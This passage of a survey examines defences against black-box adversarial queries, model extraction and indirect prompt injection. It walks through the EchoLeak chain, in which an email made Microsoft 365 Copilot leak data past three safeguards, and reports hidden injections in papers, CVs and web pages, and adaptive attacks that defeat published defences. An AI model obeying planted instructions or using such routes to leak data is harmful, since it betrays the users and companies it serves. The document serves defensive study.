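| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 0% | 100% | 7,719 |

Some of the other adapted attacks did worse, and one succeeded only 38% of the time on ImageNet, but an attacker can choose the best one. The defences added between less than $1 and about $18 in query fees to an attack. Since Blacklight rejects queries without banning anyone, the attacker might not need a second account.

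Simple fixes didn't help much. When the researchers made Blacklight stricter, its false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined it with another defence, the best attack succeeded 95% of the time. A service could return false answers to hide its rejections, but Feng and colleagues note that this might give the attacker a wrong label for an unaltered image.

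Li and colleagues had tested Blacklight against adaptive attackers who added noise, rotated the images or took larger steps, and it detected every one of these attacks that succeeded. Feng and colleagues found a better attack. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy can be measured reliably only when the attacker is properly adaptive. Better tuning may also improve these detectors only up to a point. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper bounds on how many attacks a broad class of them can catch, and examined the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

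Several newer papers claim that their defences stop Feng and colleagues' attacks. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports detecting all six adapted attacks within three queries on average and reducing their success to 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one and looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting graph, so an attacker has to disguise the whole sequence. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that neither of the two adapted attacks it tested succeeded within 50,000 queries, but it doesn't rule out success with more.

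These results are encouraging, but they come from the defences' own developers, as Blacklight's did.

### Detecting a copy in progress

None of these detectors can stop an attacker who crafts the image on a copy of the model, but the provider could still notice the queries used to build the copy. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that tries to detect these queries by measuring how far each of a customer's queries is from the nearest earlier one that got the same label.

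When someone sends ordinary images, these distances tend to follow a bell curve. But Papernot and colleagues made most of their queries by moving existing images a fixed step, so many of the distances were almost the same, which put a spike in the curve. PRADA uses a standard statistical test that gives a score near 1 for a bell curve and a lower score for other shapes. It raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95.

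On handwritten digits, PRADA detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, with no false alarms. The first 100 queries were ordinary images, so PRADA detected the attack within 20 artificial ones. A copy made from the ordinary images alone agreed with the target on only 40% of test digits, compared with 95% for one made with over 100,000 artificial queries.

Attacks were harder to detect with road signs because a car approaching a sign may send several similar pictures in a row. The detector needed a lower threshold to avoid false alarms on these sequences, and at that threshold it missed one of the four attacks completely.

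An attacker can also hide the spike by adding useless queries that fill in the rest of the curve. The PRADA researchers estimated that hiding 1,600 useful queries this way would take at least 14,274 extra ones, which would cost $1.43 at Amazon's old price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction. The attacker can instead spread the queries over many accounts, which the researchers admit would defeat PRADA. PRADA only starts testing after about 100 queries, so the attacker would need about 16 accounts for 1,600 queries. At 10 cents each, the accounts would cost $1.60.

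Some newer extraction attacks don't produce the spike. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the target with ordinary images from a different collection.

### Language models and repeated prompts

Similarity is an even weaker sign of abuse on a language model's API. A company that sorts customer complaints may send the same instructions a million times, with a different complaint each time. Prompts meant to copy a model can look just as ordinary, because the attacker may take them from encyclopedia articles or medical questions. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested PRADA's original method on text. It did no better than chance, raising alarms for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

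Liu and colleagues instead compare a batch of 1,500 prompts with prompts from the service's past honest traffic. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the detector calculates

MMD² = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within the honest prompts) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is calculated from three averages, which measure similarity among the new prompts, among the old prompts, and between the two groups. The calculation adds the first two and subtracts twice the third. If all three are 0.30, the result is zero, and the batch looks like ordinary traffic. If they are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, the result is 0.20, because the new prompts resemble one another more than they resemble the old ones. Repeated templates don't trigger an alarm if honest traffic contains them too.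 The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with one another, so they didn't need examples of attacks.

A batch can contain prompts from many accounts, so an attacker gains nothing just by spreading them out. What matters is the attacker's share of the batch:

| Attacker's share of the 1,500 prompts | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
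| 25% or more | 100% |

These are averages over 14 pairings of attack prompts with honest ones, and detection was much harder for some attacks than others. If every batch with a 5% share had a 59% chance of causing an alarm, ten batches would almost certainly expose the attacker. But an attacker whose prompts blend in well might escape detection in batch after batch.

A large provider would also have to choose its batches carefully. At the 100 million requests a day in the earlier example, Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million would be only 3% of the traffic. The share would be much higher if the provider first grouped accounts by payment details or timing. In the earlier example of a reseller's network, the laboratory sent 200,000 of the million daily requests, which would be 300 prompts in a batch of 1,500. Smaller batches would give an earlier warning but work badly. In tests on five of the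 pairings, when attack prompts made up 5% of a batch, the detector caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 prompts but only 1.2% of batches of 100.

An alarm identifies a suspicious batch of requests, not the attacker, so somebody has to investigate it. With 100 million requests a day, a false alarm rate of 0.3% would flag about 200 innocent batches every day. The real number could be higher, because the researchers measured this rate on honest prompts from the same source as the comparison prompts. For example, a hospital that suddenly starts sending thousands of medical questions to a general service might look like an attacker.

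Attackers can choose prompts that resemble honest ones, but this may make the copy worse. In a test on a model that classifies film reviews, it reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% but also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. The researchers tried only two such methods on one attack, so a more determined attacker might find a better compromise.

The detector also depends on the past traffic being honest. When Liu and colleagues mixed 5% attack prompts into it, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of honest batches and caught only 0.3% of those in which the attacker had a 5% share. A provider that had failed to notice a long extraction campaign could easily use contaminated traffic like this. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that the provider start with prompts from a trusted source and control what it adds later.

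## Preparing instructions that hijack AI assistants

Monitoring queries won't catch an attacker who never queries the target. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could make its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The flaw became known as EchoLeak, and security databases list it as CVE-2025-32711.

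EchoLeak shows what a carefully prepared indirect prompt injection can do. Most injections researchers have found in academic papers, CVs and web pages are much cruder.

### How one email could make Copilot leak data

Copilot answers questions by searching the emails and files that an employee can open, and adding the relevant ones to the model's input. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an attacker could have exploited this:

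1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, such as a project. Copilot's search retrieves the attacker's email along with the company's own documents.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and puts confidential details from the documents into a web address in its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer treats the address as the location of an image and requests it automatically. The request carries the details to the attacker's server.

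Microsoft had three safeguards that should have stopped this. A classifier checked incoming content for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a *content security policy* let the display program load images only from a list of approved sites. Aim Labs got past all three. The classifier didn't flag the email as an attack, the filter missed some kinds of link, and a Microsoft service on the approved list could fetch content from sites that weren't on it. None of the safeguards separated the outsider's text from the company's documents in step 2.

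Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025. The company made the change on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything, and published an advisory on June 11. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Microsoft also said that attackers did not access sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

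A victim would have seen at most a broken image, so the lack of customer complaints doesn't prove much. Microsoft's records would be better evidence, since the stolen data would have passed through one of its services, but outsiders can't check them.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from a working product. That overstates it, because the only known use was the researchers' own demonstration. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that had already turned up in a dozen products. The attacks he describes leak data when the user clicks a link, but EchoLeak works without a click.

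### Why a model may obey a stranger's text

A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. If s is the developer's instructions, u is the user's request and d is the text of the retrieved documents, the model chooses its answer y according to

p(y | s ⊕ u ⊕ d)

where ⊕ means joining texts end to end. Developers can put markers between the parts and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence, and the model's respect for them is a habit it learned from examples. No separate piece of software enforces it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, attribute the vulnerability to this lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data.

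*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of instructions that hijack AI assistants. It showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its developers' rules.

Database programmers once had a similar problem called *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats a name as a command. Reddy and Gujral point out that natural language lacks the fixed structure that would allow the same kind of check.

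An assistant also needs to understand the instructions in a document. If a colleague's email asks for a signed form by Friday, a good summary will mention the form and the deadline, and the user may then ask the assistant to send the form. An assistant that ignored every request in an email would be safe from injection but nearly useless for handling email. Whether an assistant should act on a request depends on who wrote the request and what the user wants, and it may not be able to tell either from the wording.

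### Four decisions that a defender can interrupt

An attacker preparing an injection must first find something the assistant will read. Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, so an email was enough. A company can narrow the attacker's options by limiting which sources an assistant searches for a given task. For example, an assistant that answers questions about holiday policy doesn't need to read incoming mail.

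The attacker also has to be able to write to that source. Anyone can email an employee, but usually only colleagues can edit an internal handbook. Even a trusted website may contain text from strangers. In the part of Khodayari and colleagues' sample that best represents the public web, 17.6% of injections were in material that other people had posted on a site, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in user comments and similar contributions.

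The harm an attacker can do depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Willison argues that data theft of this kind becomes possible whenever a system has access to private data, reads malicious content and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, but other harms remain possible. For example, an injected instruction could still make a shopping assistant with no private files buy the wrong product.

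The fourth decision is whether and how to test the instructions beforehand. An outsider couldn't test an email on the victim's Copilot, because only authenticated employees could use it. But an attacker could subscribe to the same product and send test emails to their own account. The documents and settings would differ from the victim's, but the model and filters would probably be much the same. Testing is harder for a job applicant, because employers rarely reveal which screening software they use.

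Microsoft, or any other provider in its position, can make rehearsal harder by looking for accounts whose incoming mail repeatedly sets off the injection classifier, and by applying the limits on new accounts described earlier. It can also hide the classifier's scores so that attackers can't use them to improve their emails.

### Why repeated attempts matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

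1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An injection with a 1% chance of success has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same email to 100 employees and the filter catches the first copy, it will probably catch the other 99, so the attacker has a better chance with 100 different versions.

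Rehearsal helps the attacker even more if one version in 100 works every time and the rest never work. An attacker who tries 100 random versions on their own account has the same 63% chance of finding one that works. They can then use it on every customer of the product until the provider notices.

This is why Willison says that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless". That is fair when the attacker can keep trying, but too harsh when the attacker copies a phrase from the internet, pastes it into a document and never finds out whether it worked.

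### Instructions hidden in papers and CVs

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication. Lin searched the site for typical phrases and found 18 such papers (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). In ten, the authors asked only for a favourable review; in three, they asked the AI to recommend acceptance; and in two, they asked for both. The other three contained an outline of strengths to praise and small faults to mention. Much of the wording was identical, which suggests that the authors copied it from one another.

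The true number is probably higher, because Lin could only find instructions that authors had left in a public version. Authors could put the instructions in the copy they submit to a conference and remove them before anyone else sees the paper. The same searches on four other preprint sites found nothing.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the practice as a test of reviewers who use AI when they shouldn't. Lin rejects this defense because a genuine test would only need to reveal the use of AI, and these instructions were requests for praise.

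It isn't clear how well the instructions worked. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in his own test, the hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the AI for criticism. They also do nothing if the reviewer doesn't use AI. Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences.

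Job applicants have more to gain, and many more of them have tried. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs that the recruitment company hireEZ had collected over several years. One of their two detectors compares a picture of each page with the text that software extracts from the file, and treats any text missing from the picture as suspicious. The other looks for text that a reader couldn't see, then uses a language model to classify it as deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident.

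The researchers found hidden injections in about 1% of the CVs, or roughly 2,000. The share spiked in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, although the number of CVs with injections kept growing because more people applied.

But over 90% of these injections contained no instructions at all. The applicants had hidden extra material, such as lists of skills, hoping the software would count it. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection". It's a form of cheating, but it would also work on an older program that simply counts keywords. If an injection payload has to carry an instruction, fewer than 200 of the CVs (less than one in a thousand) contained one.

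### What scans of the web found

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. An assistant that read 100 random pages a day would come across one of these pages about every three and a half years.

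Injections were less common on the most popular sites, but they were more common than usual on job listing and shopping sites, including some highly ranked ones.

The researchers added 3,312 injections from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then sorted all 15,387 by purpose. Some had more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share |
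|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Restricting the use of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, person or website | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Site operators had put 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl into their own pages. Most of them seem to have wanted to keep AI companies from collecting those pages, so the word "attacker" doesn't fit them well. They also put little work into preparation, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the injections.

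Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 language models, giving them each injection in four formats and asking them to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, and 8% for small models reading plain text. It was about 1% when the models received the page's code, which contains signs that text is hidden from human readers.

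When models received a page's code instead of plain text, injections succeeded 1.1% of the time, but the models failed to produce a usable answer about 20% of the time, mostly because the pages were too long. A compact description of the page as a browser displays it had the same injection success rate and an error rate of only 3.5%.

In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. A warning in an assistant's answer therefore doesn't mean the attack failed. The tests covered only summaries, so they don't measure how often an assistant with access to email or payments would take a harmful action.

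Google also scanned Common Crawl. It searched for common injection phrases and had its model Gemini judge the intent of each match. People then reviewed the results. The scan found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away, but only a small number of unsophisticated attempts to steal data. The number of injections classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many there were.

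Palo Alto Networks, a security company, gives a more alarming account. It says attackers are actively using injection, and describes thirteen cases from its own monitoring. In the most elaborate, a scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The company knows of no confirmed case of this working on an ad checker in actual use. Other pages contained instructions for assistants to send money or delete data.

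Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the injections in Palo Alto Networks' records, but only about 1% of those in Khodayari and colleagues' sample contained harmful commands of that kind. The two may have looked at different parts of the web, since a security company's monitoring is likely to pick up more malicious sites than a general archive does. Palo Alto Networks doesn't give a total, and it sells protection against these attacks, so its percentages are a poor guide to how common the attacks are.

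All these counts miss targeted injections, the kind that would worry a company most. Common Crawl doesn't contain private emails or internal documents. Searches for known phrases miss injections that are worded differently, such as the EchoLeak email, which read like ordinary business correspondence. A website can also show an injection only to AI assistants and a harmless page to everyone else. The scans support the claim that public injections are mostly crude, but they can't show how many targeted ones exist.

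### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested with a fixed list of old attacks or with automated attacks not designed for their defence.

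The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly used automated search. A program proposes candidate instructions, tries them on the defended system and scores the results. It then writes new candidates based on the best ones and repeats. In one version a language model suggests the changes, and in another the researchers also train that model to get better at attacking. They also used gradient methods like those used on images, but found them unreliable on text.

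| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors that look for injections | Over 90% each |
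| PIGuard | Another separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice, the second time without the user's request, and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks also succeeded in every case the researchers tried against StruQ, another training-based defence, and defeated Data Sentinel, which gives a model a small test task to see whether the untrusted text distracts it.

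These percentages count the cases in which the search eventually found something that worked, though it may have failed many times first. They don't mean that 95 out of 100 malicious emails would work. A defence can stop 99% of individual attempts and still lose in nearly every case, as in the 63% example.

The attackers also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. Those facing detectors saw the detectors' confidence scores, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Their results don't show how many queries or accounts a real attacker would need. One older gradient method takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to write a 20-token suffix. Sending that many queries to a commercial service would be conspicuous, but an attacker can run the method on a freely downloadable model, where no provider can monitor them.

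People did even better than the programs. Over 500 people with limited information about the defences entered an online contest, and they found successful attacks in every scenario, including 265 against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison is uneven because hundreds of people were competing with one program, but a popular product also attracts hundreds of people who want to break it.

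Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence secure and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed. For a company choosing a defence, a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks mainly shows that the defence stops those particular attacks.

### What the defences cost

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that a company can't "solve" injection and move on. A developer can train a model to resist injections, but training on a fixed collection of old attacks failed in these tests, as it had with images. The developer therefore has to keep finding new attacks, and repeat that work for each new model.

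Filters are easier to add because they don't require changing the model. Their main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a company's 1,000 employees each receive 100 emails a day, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them. The assistant then ignores 500 legitimate emails a day, and its answers may be incomplete without anyone knowing why. A stricter filter would block even more legitimate emails, because many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine workplace notices. Still, a filter is worth having against crude injections, which made up most of those found in the web scans.

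Separating privileges is more promising because it doesn't rely on recognising attacks. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find today's emailed invoice from the printer and enter the amount in a spreadsheet. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and enter it. The second model reads the email and returns the amount, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks whether the rules allow the data to go to its destination.

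If the email also contains an instruction to forward the company's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards files. The attacker can still put a false amount in the invoice, and the assistant will enter it.

This design limits flexibility because the first model has to plan the task before the email is read. The system therefore struggles with requests such as "deal with whatever this customer needs". Someone also has to write the rules about where data may go. CaMeL wasn't among the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although several people, including Carlini and Tramèr, worked on both papers.

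A company can get part of the same protection by keeping outsiders' emails away from the assistant. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to do this in some situations after EchoLeak. An accountant who mostly asks about internal reports would hardly notice, but a salesperson, whose most important emails come from customers, would lose much of the assistant's value. Blocking all outside images in Copilot's answers would have inconvenienced both of them less, and would have closed the route that let EchoLeak work without a click.

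With human confirmation, the assistant asks the user before it sends a message, spends money or deletes a file. These requests interrupt the user, and someone who has approved 50 harmless ones in a day may not read the next. Confirmation also covers only what the developer thought of as an action. In EchoLeak, the data left when Copilot displayed its answer, so there was no action for the user to confirm.

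Several weak defences together can do better than one. If a filter lets through 1% of attacks and the user wrongly approves 10% of those, the chance of success per attempt falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls from 63% to about 10%. But this calculation assumes the filter and the user fail independently. An injection that gets past the filter because it looks like routine business will probably fool the user for the same reason.
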